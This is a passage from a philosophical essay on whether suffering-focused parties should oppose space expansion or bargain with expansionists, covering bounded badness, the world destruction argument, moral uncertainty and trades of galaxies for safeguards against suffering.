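Suffering-focused parties may also benefit from one another's efforts. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* uses the term "moral public good" for something that people value whether or not they contributed to it. An emptied galaxy is such a good for people who care about suffering. People are usually tempted to let others provide public goods. Someone who cares partly about suffering and partly about their own estate, for example, would prefer that a neighbour emptied the galaxy. A strict negative utilitarian is much less tempted, because they would want the saved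 resources only for other ways of preventing suffering.

The law has sometimes stopped people from holding resources they want to leave unused. *Arguing that conservation should be allowed to pay its own way*, by the environmental law professor James Salzman, describes a 2016 auction in which a company paid $2,500 for the right to drill for oil and gas on 1,120 acres near Arches National Park. When the US Bureau of Land Management found out that the environmentalist Terry Tempest Williams had created the company to keep the oil in the ground, it cancelled the lease. Under "use it or lose it" rules, people who want to keep trees standing or land ungrazed often can't bid. Salzman thinks the rules may have made sense when the government wanted to settle the West quickly. A similar rule for space would leave a suffering-focused party with nothing, however large its fair share might have been.

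### Whether the badness of suffering levels off

The 100-galaxy example treats the ninety-fifth galaxy of suffering as being as bad as the first. The table compares this with two other ways badness could depend on *b*, the number of galaxies that contain suffering. The first two rows show the gain from removing the suffering from one galaxy when all 100 contain it, and when only one does.

| | Linear: −*b* | Levelling off: −*b* / (*b* + 1) | Accelerating: −*b*² |
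|---|---|---|---|
| Emptying the first of 100 | 1 | 0.0001 | 199 |
| Emptying the last | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Suffering in 50 for certain | −50 | −0.98 | −2,500 |
| Coin toss between 100 and none | −50 | −0.50 | −5,000 |

If each additional galaxy that others control adds more badness than the last, the party is risk-averse about other people's galaxies, though not about its own. If each adds less, the party would much rather take a 50% chance of getting everything than a guaranteed half. Tomasik warns that some parties would refuse to compromise for this reason, such as someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, but expects them to be rare. A suffering-focused party would also refuse if it thought that a universe with 50 galaxies of misery was about as bad as one with 100.

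Forethought's arguments against any meaningful lower bound on value are mostly about trading suffering for happiness. If a world is so bad that further suffering hardly counts, then someone who aggregates happiness and suffering separately should accept any amount of further suffering in return for a little happiness, which Forethought finds "totally wrong". Strict negative utilitarians would never want that trade, but they face a version of the problem that doesn't involve happiness. On the levelling-off curve above, suffering in 99 galaxies is worth −0.99. A coin toss between suffering in 48 galaxies and suffering in a billion is worth slightly more, so the party should take it, though hardly anyone who worries about suffering would.

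MacAskill nevertheless takes levelling off seriously in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft of a new theory of the value of populations. It starts from the thought that a universe filled with copies of one blissful mind would be worse than one with a great variety of excellent lives. MacAskill pictures all possible kinds of experience as a colour wheel in the dark. Each good experience adds current to the lights over its own spot and nearby spots, but each further copy brightens them by less. Bad experiences light a separate wheel, and the value of a world is the total brightness of the good wheel minus that of the bad one.

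This makes goodness bounded, because only so much of the wheel can be lit up. MacAskill leaves open whether suffering should work the same way, and tests the idea by comparing two hells of equal size. In one, everyone endures a different form of torture, while in the other, everyone is a copy of the worst-off person in the first. MacAskill is inclined to think the varied hell is worse, but finds this intuition less clear than the one about good lives.

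In the 100-galaxy example, suppose the badness of each kind of suffering levels off separately, along the curve in the table, and that different kinds don't overlap. If all 95 settled galaxies contain the same kind, the total is about −0.99, and emptying one galaxy gains about 0.0001. If they contain 95 different kinds, the total is −47.5, and emptying one gains 0.5. The suffering-focused party would therefore value emptying a galaxy more than 4,000 times as much in the second case, even though the galaxy contains the same amount of pain in both.

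According to Forethought, both linear and bounded badness lead to trouble. If badness is linear while goodness is bounded, a guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering can be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss with an inconceivably small chance that a vast number of people have lives slightly not worth living. If badness levels off, then in a world that already contains enough suffering, adding any amount of similar suffering can be worth it for one barely good life. MacAskill calls the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against the theory. If badness stayed almost linear until an extremely low floor, the problem would be confined to astronomical numbers of near-copies, but it would not disappear.

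If the floor is further below zero than the ceiling is above it, some large and varied population of suffering people is too bad for any amount of happiness to outweigh. MacAskill recognises this as a weak form of threshold negative utilitarianism. Unlike the versions that Ord and Gustafsson attack, it has no point at which slightly worse pain becomes incomparably worse, and it satisfies continuity, so it fits Forethought's classification.

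Linear badness still seems the better choice for a suffering-focused party. People usually give suffering priority because of what it is like for the victim, and a person in agony is no better off because others elsewhere are in the same agony. The fanatical examples are also less troubling for expansion, because they rely on outcomes of unlimited size. If 20 billion galaxies could be settled and each could hold at most one unit of suffering, the worst possible expansion would be 20 billion times as bad as one galaxy holding that unit. A chance of that expansion smaller than one in 20 billion could not outweigh the certainty of one such galaxy.

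The choice may not matter much in practice either. If the curve applies to all the suffering in an enormous universe, everything that settlers from Earth could add lies on a short, nearly straight piece of it, just as with goods. That piece might be almost flat, which would matter to someone who weighs suffering against happiness. Strict negative utilitarians count only suffering, so a flatter line would not change any of their decisions.

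### A hermit, a preservationist and a party that minds only Earth

Three other parties show what the distinction between use, control and others' use can and can't do.

| Party | Own use | Control | Others' use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermit | Soon satisfied | Soon satisfied | Indifferent |
| Strict negative utilitarian | Zero, except to prevent suffering | Linear where others would cause suffering | Minds the suffering in it |
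| Wilderness preservationist | Zero | Linear where others would settle | Minds all of it |
| Party that minds only suffering on Earth | Zero, except to prevent that suffering | One planet | Minds only what happens on Earth |

The hermit, who wants a quiet moon and no visitors, would use about as few resources as the strict negative utilitarian or Tomasik's egoist with her single copy. But if offered another 1,000 galaxies, the hermit would have no reason to accept, while the strict negative utilitarian would take them all and keep everyone else out.

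The preservationist would do that too, so even their demand for control doesn't distinguish the two. They differ if settlers could guarantee that nobody in a galaxy would ever suffer. The strict negative utilitarian would then stop objecting, but the preservationist would still see a ruined wilderness. They would also disagree about a galaxy full of starving animals, which the negative utilitarian would want to change and the preservationist would want to leave alone.

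Some preservationists, however, have quickly diminishing rather than linear returns to resources. Forethought mentions groups that might want to protect particularly beautiful areas of the cosmos, and a finite list of such areas can satisfy them. Tomasik's deep ecologists, who want to keep Earth's ecosystems as they are, may care more about the variety of species than the number of animals, and some might be content with lifelike robots.

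The last party fits worst, because returns to resources measure how much a party wants and not where it wants it. Suppose its values assign −1 to any future with suffering on Earth and 0 to any other, whatever happens in the rest of the universe. Eliminating 99% of the suffering on Earth would gain it nothing unless the rest were eliminated too. Counted in galaxies, it is one of the easiest parties to satisfy, since it needs one planet and is indifferent to 20 billion galaxies. But almost everybody else wants that planet as well. Even MacAskill's common-sense utopia has hardly any animal suffering rather than none, so this party would regard it as a total failure, and no number of distant galaxies could make up for that. A milder version, on which each reduction in Earth's suffering counted for something, would leave far more room for agreement. Either version is probably rare, because people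 who worry about suffering seldom have a reason to count only the suffering on Earth.

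## Whether to oppose expansion outright

If other people's expansion is bad, the simplest response is to try to stop it. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. Expansion would add suffering in expectation.
2. Opposition could prevent it.
3. Nothing else would reduce suffering more.
4. No other moral consideration forbids opposition.
5. So suffering-focused parties should oppose expansion.

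Opposition here means trying to keep space unsettled, whether by persuasion, law or force. Negotiating for gentler settlement is a different strategy.

### Whether expansion would add suffering

Settling space always carries some risk of astronomical suffering, as Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization* argues. For a strict negative utilitarian, that risk establishes the first premise unless expansion would prevent at least as much suffering as it caused.

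The academic debate has mostly concerned a narrower danger, war between settlers. Torres concluded in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (2018) that colonising the universe could make human annihilation more likely. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), by the philosopher John Danaher on Philosophical Disquisitions, reconstructs the argument of a journal article about suffering that Torres published the same year. The argument starts from Hobbes's claim that people without a government fight over scarce goods, out of fear, and for reputation. Torres argues that only a common authority could keep the peace among settlers, and that no authority could govern across interstellar distances. Settling space therefore carries a risk of catastrophic war that nobody can remove. Torres thinks we should choose the option with the best worst case, and concludes that the longer we delay settlement,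 the better.

Torres argues that a common authority would fail because separated settlers would evolve into different species, messages between them would take too long, and their weapons would be too destructive for deterrence to work. In one of Torres's scenarios, a colony converts to extreme negative utilitarianism and tries to wipe out everything that can suffer.

The point about distance is strong. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, cites an estimate, based on the history of large empires, that a government could reach only about six light months from its centre. The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light years away.

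It is less clear that settlers without a government would fight. Danaher thinks isolated colonies with no shared resources would have little reason to care what their neighbours 200 light years away were doing. Ćirković (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, adds that invaders would face huge delays, defenders could destroy whatever the invaders wanted, and billions of undefended stars would be easier to take. A weapon that could tear the Milky Way apart would have to release more energy than 3,000 suns would if all their mass were converted into energy. Ćirković also expects our descendants to outgrow the evolved drives behind aggression, a prediction as speculative as any of Torres's.

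Much of this dispute is about extinction rather than lasting misery. The political scientist Daniel Deudney fears that settlers could turn asteroid defences into weapons against Earth. Gottlieb replies that defences spread around the solar system would also be better at stopping natural asteroids. Neither point helps much in estimating how much suffering a surviving civilisation would cause.

Other replies depend on counting happiness. Torres worries that someone would simulate billions of minds in agony. Ćirković answers that the benefits of such simulations would make up for the harm "even on the most suffering-averse moral theories", but this is false of strict negative utilitarianism, on which no benefit makes up for any harm. Gottlieb discusses a scenario in which 10 billion people live on Earth much as they do now, 2 billion on Venus have chronic lung disease, and half a million on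 Mars are worse off still. Gottlieb thinks this is better than having no settlers on most reasonable theories, so long as the settlers' lives are worth living. Gottlieb also reserves the term "s-risk" for futures in which lives are much worse on the whole, so a vast number of extra victims doesn't by itself make a future an s-risk.

Gottlieb favours settlement, with low confidence. A strict negative utilitarian could accept all of Gottlieb's factual claims about Venus and Mars and still oppose it. Torres's critics have weakened the case for expecting war, but there are reasons to expect some suffering even without war.

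### Whether opposition could prevent it

Tomasik expects outright opposition to space expansion to fail, because someone will probably continue to develop the technology for it, and stopping everyone would take extreme measures. Those who continue will eventually hold most of the world's power, and they will tend to be the people who most want to settle space, since those who don't will have dropped out.

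A successful ban would also have to last, and Earth may remain habitable for another billion years. A ban with a 99% chance of surviving each century has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting 100,000 years.

A temporary ban achieves very little by itself, since few galaxies become unreachable in a century. Torres is right that delay could be valuable to someone who fears suffering, but nearly all of its value would come from using the time to make settlement safer.

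Extinction would be a more lasting obstacle to expansion, which raises the uncomfortable question of whether to try to prevent it. Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets over possible futures. It makes a future more likely but often does little to improve that future. In his essay on downside-focused views, Gloor concludes that, on those views, this work is unpromising and might do slight harm. He makes an exception for work on artificial intelligence, because an AI that wiped out humanity would probably expand into space itself.

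However, Gloor estimates that 80 to 90% of large catastrophes from nuclear war or engineered disease would only delay expansion, because the survivors' descendants would eventually rebuild. Suppose expansion by the present civilisation would cause 1 unit of suffering and expansion by a rebuilt one would cause *r* units. If the chance of rebuilding is 80%, the catastrophe leads to 0.8*r* units in expectation, which is more than 1 when *r* is above 1.25. If the chance is 90%, the threshold falls to about 1.11. So even ignoring the suffering it would cause directly, the catastrophe would increase expected suffering if the survivors' descendants were a little crueller or more careless than we are.

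Gloor suspects that a rebuilt civilisation would be worse, though probably not by enough to be decisive, and has little confidence in either judgement. He is more confident that downside-focused people should not increase extinction risk and should look for more cooperative ways to reduce suffering.

### Whether anything else would do better

The main alternative to outright opposition is compromise. Tomasik would let others spread into space if they gave more weight to the suffering that might result. Opposition has only a tiny chance of complete success, and a compromise is much more likely to prevent an appreciable fraction of the suffering. If expansion turned out to reduce suffering overall, a compromise would still have helped, while successful opposition would have made things worse.

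A fraction could be worth a great deal to a suffering-focused party if it removed the worst futures. Ajantaival (2022) quotes an FAQ on negative utilitarianism which says that a future without expansion is better than a decent future where people take suffering seriously, but that this difference is small compared with the difference between the decent future and one that goes badly wrong. A suffering-focused party can therefore get most of what it wants by avoiding the worst futures, which almost everyone else also wants to avoid.

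Tomasik also appeals to game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which computer programs played this game repeatedly. The most successful programs were "nice", meaning they never defected first. Tomasik concludes that suffering reducers shouldn't be the first to turn against supporters of settlement, but should be willing to stop cooperating for a time if those supporters ignore their concerns.

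This advice suits today's arguments over research and funding, where the same people deal with one another repeatedly. It is less reliable for dividing up the galaxies. If MacAskill is right that the first wave of settlement could fix the allocation more or less permanently, there may be no later chance to punish a broken promise.

Tomasik's last reason is that hostile opposition to settlement could make "suffering reducer" a term of abuse, even though nearly everyone already cares about preventing suffering. Suffering reducers would then have less influence over how settlers treated animals and simulated minds. Similarly, Nazi atrocities made eugenics more taboo than it would otherwise have been, and a few violent activists have damaged the public image of animal advocacy. Tomasik resisted the case for cooperation when Carl Shulman first made it, but later accepted it.

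These reasons are strongest against sabotage and threats. People who campaign peacefully against settlement would not necessarily make themselves hated, and Tomasik thinks society should discuss whether to settle space at all. But campaigning for a ban uses time and goodwill that could go towards reducing suffering in whatever settlement happens.

### The world destruction argument

The most extreme form of opposition would be to make sure that nobody was left to expand. Critics have long argued that strict negative utilitarianism implies that if someone could painlessly kill everyone, doing so would be right, since it would prevent all future suffering. Because killing everyone would be wrong, they conclude that the theory must be false. R. N. Smart made this objection in 1958. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, traces the idea to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius,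 who raised it against his own theory in 1955.

Knutsson replies that classical utilitarianism has a parallel problem. Suppose that people now alive and their descendants would have 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and that killing everyone would make room for new beings with 200 units of happiness and 50 of suffering. A classical utilitarian should favour the killing, because it would raise net happiness from 90 to 150. A strict negative utilitarian would rather leave everyone alive, because replacing them would raise suffering from 10 to 50. Classical utilitarianism would even require killing everyone in a paradise without suffering if their replacements would be slightly happier. Knutsson concludes that the world destruction argument gives nobody a reason to prefer classical to negative utilitarianism.

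This is convincing as a comparison of the two theories, but it doesn't help against critics who reject both because they believe in a right not to be killed. Knutsson also argues that killing to prevent harm is less objectionable than killing to create happiness, and gives the example of a police officer who shoots someone about to kill members of the public. But the officer shoots an attacker, whereas most of the people who would die in the world destruction case threaten nobody and want to go on living.

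Ajantaival defends minimalist views by separating whether an empty world would be better from whether anyone should try to create one. He accepts that an empty world would be better than a near-perfect paradise in which one person had one slight problem. Like Vinding in the muzak-and-potatoes case, he attributes resistance to this conclusion to status quo bias, since if only outcomes matter, ending the paradise is no different from declining to create it. On minimalist views, a world full of completely untroubled lives would also be just as good as an empty one, and far more people want such a world.

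In practice, nobody can choose between a perfect world and nothing. Ajantaival points out that consequentialists should care about total suffering across all of space and time, and have no special reason to aim for a perfect final state. People are easily drawn to complete solutions. In one experiment, participants preferred saving 225 lives out of 300 to saving 230 out of 920, though most agreed on reflection that saving more lives was better. Ending all suffering on Earth may have the same appeal, even if preventing suffering on billions of other planets would do far more good.

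Trying to empty the world by force would also weaken the norms against violence that help prevent the worst futures. Ajantaival therefore recommends that minimalists treat nonviolence as absolute in practice and absorb the rule so deeply that they can't talk themselves out of it.

Knutsson finds this kind of reply unsatisfactory. Even if the theory's followers should become people who would never kill, the theory still implies that killing everyone would be right whenever that would minimise suffering. He is right about what the theory implies, and Ajantaival is right about how its followers should behave. Avoiding that implication requires changing the theory.

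Häyry gives weight to autonomy in order to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. A simpler change is to deny that the act with the best outcome is always right. Someone can believe that only suffering makes an outcome worse and also believe that nobody may kill innocent people to improve it. Gloor holds a mixed view of this sort, which combines concern for suffering with a duty to respect other people's life goals. Moral limits like these rule out violence but not peaceful campaigning against space settlement.

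### Acting on a view that might be wrong

Doubt about one's own moral theory counts against even peaceful opposition. Suppose someone thinks classical utilitarianism has a probability *p* of being right and strict negative utilitarianism has the remaining probability, and suppose the two theories agree about how bad suffering is. For a galaxy with *h* units of happiness and *b* units of suffering, the expected value is

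*p*(*h* − *b*) − (1 − *p*)*b* = *ph* − *b*

Settling the galaxy has positive expected value when *p*, the probability of classical utilitarianism, is greater than *b*/*h*, the ratio of suffering to happiness. If the galaxy has 99 parts happiness to 1 part suffering, a probability of just over 1% is enough to favour settling it. If it has only twice as much happiness as suffering, the probability has to be above 50%. The uncertain person behaves like a weak negative utilitarian who counts suffering 1/*p* times as much as happiness.

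Gloor objects that this method almost always favours whichever theory implies that the most is at stake. He gives more weight to an imagined parliament in which each moral view gets delegates in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain. If suffering-focused views had 90% of the delegates, the other 10% could not overrule them, but the majority might still agree to a carefully limited expansion in return for support on something else. A parliament favours expansion less than the formula does, but it still gives an uncertain person a reason to look for a compromise before demanding a ban.

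Some people go further and argue from moral uncertainty that even someone with little confidence in the value of a happy future should make preventing extinction a top priority, because wiser descendants could then decide whether to settle space. Gloor thinks this gives far too much weight to keeping options open. Thoughtful, compassionate descendants might well make the right decision, but futures they control are already among the safest, and the danger comes mainly from futures in which nobody wise gets to decide. Tomasik has a similar worry. He expects that most people would use a vast new source of computing power to run more minds, some of which would suffer.

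This is a good reason not to leave everything to future generations, but it doesn't support a permanent ban. Someone who distrusts future decision-makers can try to improve their values and institutions, which would help whether or not expansion turned out to be worthwhile.

### If the party were strong

Ajantaival distinguishes between what a small group should do with its limited resources and what a whole society should do if its members agreed. For example, he thinks the world should ideally close every factory farm, but that a small group trying to do so by force would fail and turn more powerful people against its cause.

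Several arguments against opposing expansion apply only to a party too weak to stop it. A party strong enough to stop expansion has no reason to accept Tomasik's prediction of failure, and it would already hold the power that he expects to pass to the settlers. It would have less need of a good reputation, and less to fear from retaliation unless it expected to lose its power or meet someone stronger. Gloor's estimate that most catastrophes would only delay expansion doesn't depend on the party's strength, but it wouldn't apply to a peaceful ban that the party could maintain indefinitely.

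The moral objections to violence apply even to a powerful party, because a right not to be killed protects people from the strong as well as the weak. Having power is also no evidence that a party's moral theory is true. A powerful party should arguably worry more about moral error, since nobody else could correct its mistakes.

Ajantaival also argues that a civilisation with the power and will to end all suffering on Earth could probably do more good by surviving and preventing suffering elsewhere. But this is true only if there is suffering within reach that it could prevent, or other civilisations whose expansion it could improve. Otherwise, the argument gives the civilisation no reason to leave Earth.

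His claim that a world of untroubled lives is as good as an empty one is also less useful to a strong party than it seems. In expectation, a populated world can be as good as an empty one only if it carries no risk of suffering or prevents at least as much suffering elsewhere as it is expected to contain. A weak party has a reason to support the populated world, because other people prefer it and the party needs their cooperation, but a strong party that cared only about suffering could disregard their preference.

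The argument for opposing expansion therefore succeeds for a strict negative utilitarian party that is certain of its theory, can keep space empty forever without violence, and has no suffering to prevent elsewhere, but no suffering-focused party is close to that position.

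## What suffering-focused parties can offer expansionists, and what they would ask

A suffering-focused party that can't stop expansion may still have something expansionists want, because it has a claim on some galaxies, or at least a chance of winning them, and little use for most of them. Tomasik suggests trading this claim or chance for less suffering in other people's expansion. If other factions plan to run computations that contain suffering, negative utilitarians could offer them stars and planets in exchange for using slightly less efficient algorithms that don't suffer.

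The idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who pointed out that a polluter and its neighbours can often reach a settlement by bargaining. If a filter costs a factory $100 a day and the smoke does $500 of damage, the neighbours can pay the factory $200 a day to fit one, and both sides gain. Trading galaxies is more complicated, because every galaxy that a strict negative utilitarian hands over is one more galaxy with suffering in it. The trade therefore has to prevent more suffering elsewhere than the handover causes.

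People already make deals a little like this. The political scientist Pelc describes one from 1987 in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* The environmental group Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon in return. More than 140 similar swaps have followed. Pelc also sees moral trade in the labour and environmental rules of modern trade agreements. Rich countries open their markets, and poorer ones adopt standards that people in rich countries care about. Tomasik's proposal has the same structure, with access to galaxies instead of markets.

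### What the party can give

The 100-galaxy example makes the possible offers easier to compare. In it, the party keeps 5 galaxies empty, and each of the expansionist's 95 yields 1 unit of value and 1 of suffering. Suppose a safeguard, meaning a rule or design that makes settlement less painful, would remove 90% of the suffering in a galaxy but reduce the value the expansionist gets there by 2%.

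| Offer | Cost to the suffering-focused party | Worth to the expansionist |
|---|---|---|
| Cede a galaxy outright | 1 unit of suffering | 1 unit of value |
| Open a galaxy to settlement under strict rules | 0.1 units of suffering | 0.98 units of value |
| End opposition to expansion | The chance that opposition would have succeeded | The same chance of losing everything, plus the cost of the fight |
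| Give political support | Little, if it would otherwise have stayed neutral | A lot if the decision is close, otherwise little |
| Work on dangers that both sides fear | Little or nothing | Possibly a lot, but it might get this for free |

A suffering-focused party makes a far better offer by opening a galaxy under strict rules than by ceding it outright. The expansionist gets almost as much, and the party accepts only a tenth of the suffering. A party that gives up territory should therefore attach its rules before handing it over. It can also be flexible about location. Tomasik imagines paperclip makers, who need planets for their metal, swapping with makers of happy minds, who need stars for their energy. A party that needs only a research station can put it somewhere nobody else wants.

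A suffering-focused party that owns no galaxies can still offer something valuable by ending its opposition to expansion. If both sides have linear values, a 1% chance of keeping all 100 galaxies empty matters as much to each side as certain control of one galaxy. But the party has to be giving up a campaign it would really have fought, since starting one only to win concessions for stopping is closer to making a threat.

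Tomasik mentions a version people could try now, in which suffering reducers and supporters of space settlement cancel their opposing donations and fund something they both like. Ord's gun rights and gun control donors made the same kind of deal. Such deals are rare in real life, and Tomasik suggests several reasons. Each side may believe that its own campaign achieves more per dollar, and the less effective side won't want to admit it by accepting any exchange rate except one to one. Some people donate mainly to show which side they are on. In 2012 a tax law professor at UCLA tried to set up RePledge, a platform for cancelling opposing donations in the US presidential election. Pelc reports that the Federal Election Commission eventually approved it, but the founder estimated that it would cost $2 million and never raised the money.

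A small movement has few votes to offer, so its expertise may matter more than its political support. People who have spent years thinking about how settlement could go wrong can help expansionists prevent those outcomes.

The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that preventing the worst outcomes is already common ground. This makes joint work on them easy to start, but it also makes it hard for suffering-focused parties to get anything in return. An expansionist has no reason to offer concessions for help preventing a cosmic war if a suffering-focused party would have helped anyway. It might offer them for work on a danger that threatens the expansionist's plans more than it threatens to cause suffering.

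### What it would ask for

The most important request is probably a ban on painful computations. Tomasik worries about "suffering subroutines", parts of a larger program that work enough like the pain processes in a brain that they might suffer. An advanced civilisation could run these in enormous numbers simply because they are useful.

A total ban might require too large a sacrifice. In one of Tomasik's scenarios, a robotics company trains its machines with an algorithm that is extremely effective but makes them suffer. After a long fight in the legislature, the two sides agree that the company may use the algorithm only when it shows an ethics committee a clear need, much as committees now review animal experiments.

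An invented example shows why both sides might like this. Suppose the company has ten equally large and equally painful uses for the algorithm. Switching to a painless alternative loses 1% of the output in each of nine uses and 50% in the tenth. Banning the algorithm everywhere removes all the suffering and reduces total output by 5.9%. If the committee approves only the tenth use, 90% of the suffering is removed and total output falls by 0.9%. Removing the remaining tenth of the suffering would reduce output by another 5 percentage points, more than five times the loss from removing the first nine tenths.

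Simulations are a similar case. Some people may want to watch simulated wildlife, and Tomasik suggests they might accept a version in which the computer skips the parts of the animals' brains that suffer. He also imagines rival artificial intelligences simulating huge numbers of possible battles in fine detail, because cruder simulations would predict the outcome less well. Military planners would be harder to satisfy, since leaving out the soldiers' pain could increase their side's risk of losing the war.

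How much an expansionist gives up by agreeing to a request also depends on what they value. Total utilitarians should be happy to stop spreading wild animals to other planets, since there are surely better ways to use a star's energy to create happiness. But for some people, spreading life is the whole purpose of expanding into space. Tomasik quotes Marshall Savage's 1994 book on colonising the galaxy, in which Savage imagines lighting a "green fire-brand" of life from star to star and calls refusing to do so "a crime of unutterable magnitude". Giving Savage a galaxy would not compensate him for a rule that it had to stay lifeless.

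Even then, the two sides may be able to find a request that requires a smaller sacrifice. In Tomasik's example, deep ecologists might bargain with animal welfarists, who want to remove the suffering in wild ecosystems even if that means losing most habitats. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning complete control, which it values at 100, so fighting is worth 50 to each. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and add robots and painless simulations. Each side might value this outcome at 60.

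Most expansionists would give up almost nothing by accepting limits on the worst uses of resources, such as torture for entertainment. How much a suffering-focused party gains from these limits depends on its moral theory. Suppose 1% of all suffering is extreme. Preventing that 1% achieves nearly everything that matters to someone who gives extreme suffering lexical priority, but it may achieve only 1% of what matters to a strict negative utilitarian who adds up all suffering. The latter share would be larger if extreme pain counts for more per hour.

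The party might also ask everyone to wait while researchers work on better safeguards. A patient expansionist would lose almost nothing from a century's delay, but people who hope to see other stars themselves would lose a great deal. Tomasik thinks waiting and learning more would probably benefit the winners enough for them to compensate the losers, but he expects suffering reducers to be among the losers unless they get extra concessions.

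### How much a small share can buy

Suppose the party cedes all 5 of its galaxies and the expansionist applies the safeguard everywhere. The expansionist then settles 100 galaxies and gets 0.98 units of value from each, so its total rises from 95 to 98. Suffering falls from 95 to 10. Both sides gain, the suffering-focused party by a great deal, even though no galaxies are left empty.

To generalise this, let *s* be the party's share of all galaxies, and *f* the fraction of all galaxies where the expansionist uses the safeguard. Where it is used, the safeguard reduces suffering by a proportion *r* and value by a proportion *c*. The table gives total suffering and total value as fractions of what they would be if the expansionist settled everything without safeguards.

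| | No deal | The party cedes its whole share |
|---|---|---|
| Expansionist's value | 1 − *s* | 1 − *fc* |
| Suffering | 1 − *s* | 1 − *fr* |

The expansionist gains if *fc* is less than *s*, and the suffering-focused party gains if *fr* is greater than *s*. So both gain when

*s*/*r* < *f* < *s*/*c*

where *f* can't be more than 1. There is no such *f* unless *r* is greater than *c*. In other words, the safeguard has to remove a larger proportion of the suffering than of the value.

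This explains why a strict negative utilitarian shouldn't just try to trade for empty galaxies. Leaving a galaxy empty prevents all its suffering but also eliminates all its value to the expansionist, so *r* and *c* are both 1, and whatever one side gains the other loses. Trade helps only if someone can separate the suffering from what the expansionist wants.

The next table gives the range of deals for shares of different sizes, with *r* at 90% and *c* at 2%.

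| Share the party cedes | Least coverage it should accept | Most coverage the expansionist would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 5% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 50% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 100% |
| 50% | 55.6% | 100% |
| 95% | No coverage is enough | 100% |

A suffering-focused party with only 0.1% of 20 billion galaxies can trade its 20 million for safeguards on up to a billion, or 5% of the total. At that limit, it prevents 45 times as much suffering as it would by keeping its own galaxies empty. A party with no territory could make the same deal if it had a 0.1% chance of stopping expansion altogether.

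A party with 95 galaxies should not cede them all, because 100 galaxies with safeguards would contain 10 units of suffering, while the expansionist's 5 without safeguards would contain only 5. But it could cede some. If it ceded 20 and the expansionist applied safeguards in all 25 of its galaxies, suffering would fall from 5 to 2.5, and the expansionist's value would rise from 5 to 24.5.

The party doesn't need to be very confident that the safeguards will work, either. Suppose it cedes 5 galaxies in return for safeguards everywhere, and they either work as planned or do nothing. The deal reduces expected suffering if the safeguards have more than a 5.6% chance of working. The expansionist would accept losing up to 5% of its value to the safeguards.

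The suffering-focused party also doesn't have to give up all 5 of its galaxies. If it cedes only 2, the expansionist can apply the safeguard to all 97 it then holds and still come out slightly ahead, with 95.06 units of value. Suffering falls to 9.7. Where the two sides would settle between these deals depends on their bargaining power. The difference matters little to the suffering-focused party, because keeping the other 3 galaxies empty prevents only 0.3 units of suffering once the safeguards are in place.

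These calculations assume an expansionist with linear values. A party that is almost satisfied with one galaxy has little interest in five more. It will also barely notice a safeguard that only uses up 2% of its resources, so a small favour close to home might be enough to win its agreement. But if the safeguard bans something the party treasures, extra galaxies won't make up for the loss.

### Whether safeguards are cheap

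The 2% figure is only an assumption, and competition could make the true figure much higher. If settlers who care about suffering travel more slowly than settlers who don't, they might lose most of the galaxies before they could apply any safeguards.

Carl Shulman argues that caring about welfare would barely slow a civilisation's expansion. One civilisation might care only about spreading as fast as possible, while another that starts at about the same time wants to fill the universe with rich and happy lives. The second can also travel at nearly full speed, and wait until it has reached the most distant galaxies before doing anything else. Its probes have to carry extra instructions, but these are tiny compared with the navigation data, engines and fuel that any probe needs. If the instructions slow the probes by one part in a trillion, the probes will be a hundredth of a light year behind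 after 10 billion light years. The expansion of space limits how far anyone can go, so this gap can't keep growing until it is decisive, as it would in an endless universe.

A probe should be able to carry a rule against causing suffering as easily as a plan for creating happiness. Tomasik thinks a compromise would be easiest to reach before the first probes leave. The parties could divide up the universe in advance or send out probes that all carry the same agreed instructions. Using the same instructions everywhere would also remove the temptation to grab more than one's share.

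But some safeguards are needed before the race is over. The software that guides the probes might suffer, as might the minds in simulations used to plan routes or prepare for war. Settlers would also need to plan how to avoid terrible conflicts before they met anyone else. A civilisation that doesn't mind suffering could skip these safeguards. Most of a probe is fuel and machinery, so the suffering on board would probably be a small part of the total, but preparing for conflict could take time and resources that a ruthless rival would spend on speed.

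The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more worried about such rivals. In a 2025 talk, he argued that good values, including the prevention of suffering, may be inherently worse at competing than "locust-like" values that pursue growth and power for their own sake. One commenter guessed that doing nothing about locust-like values would lose about 20% of the future's value, and thought serious countermeasures would be needed unless defenders had a large enough advantage in space combat.

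That guess gives an idea of how much competition could matter, though it isn't an estimate of how much value safeguards would sacrifice. If safeguards reduce the expansionist's value by 20% instead of 2%, ceding 5 galaxies would compensate for them on at most 25 galaxies, not on all 100. Shulman's argument is a good reason to think the race itself won't add much to the loss. But it doesn't cover the loss after the race, when settlers have to live with slower algorithms and fewer simulations for as long as their stars last.

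### Many people who mind suffering a little

Most expansionists care about suffering, but they care about other things more. If there are enough of them, they may be able to provide the resources for safeguards themselves, without anyone giving up a galaxy.

Forethought gives an example in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each owner values the simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as the civilisations. Acting alone, they all choose the simulations. But if they all agree to create civilisations instead, each gets a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much to them, which makes them a thousand times better off.

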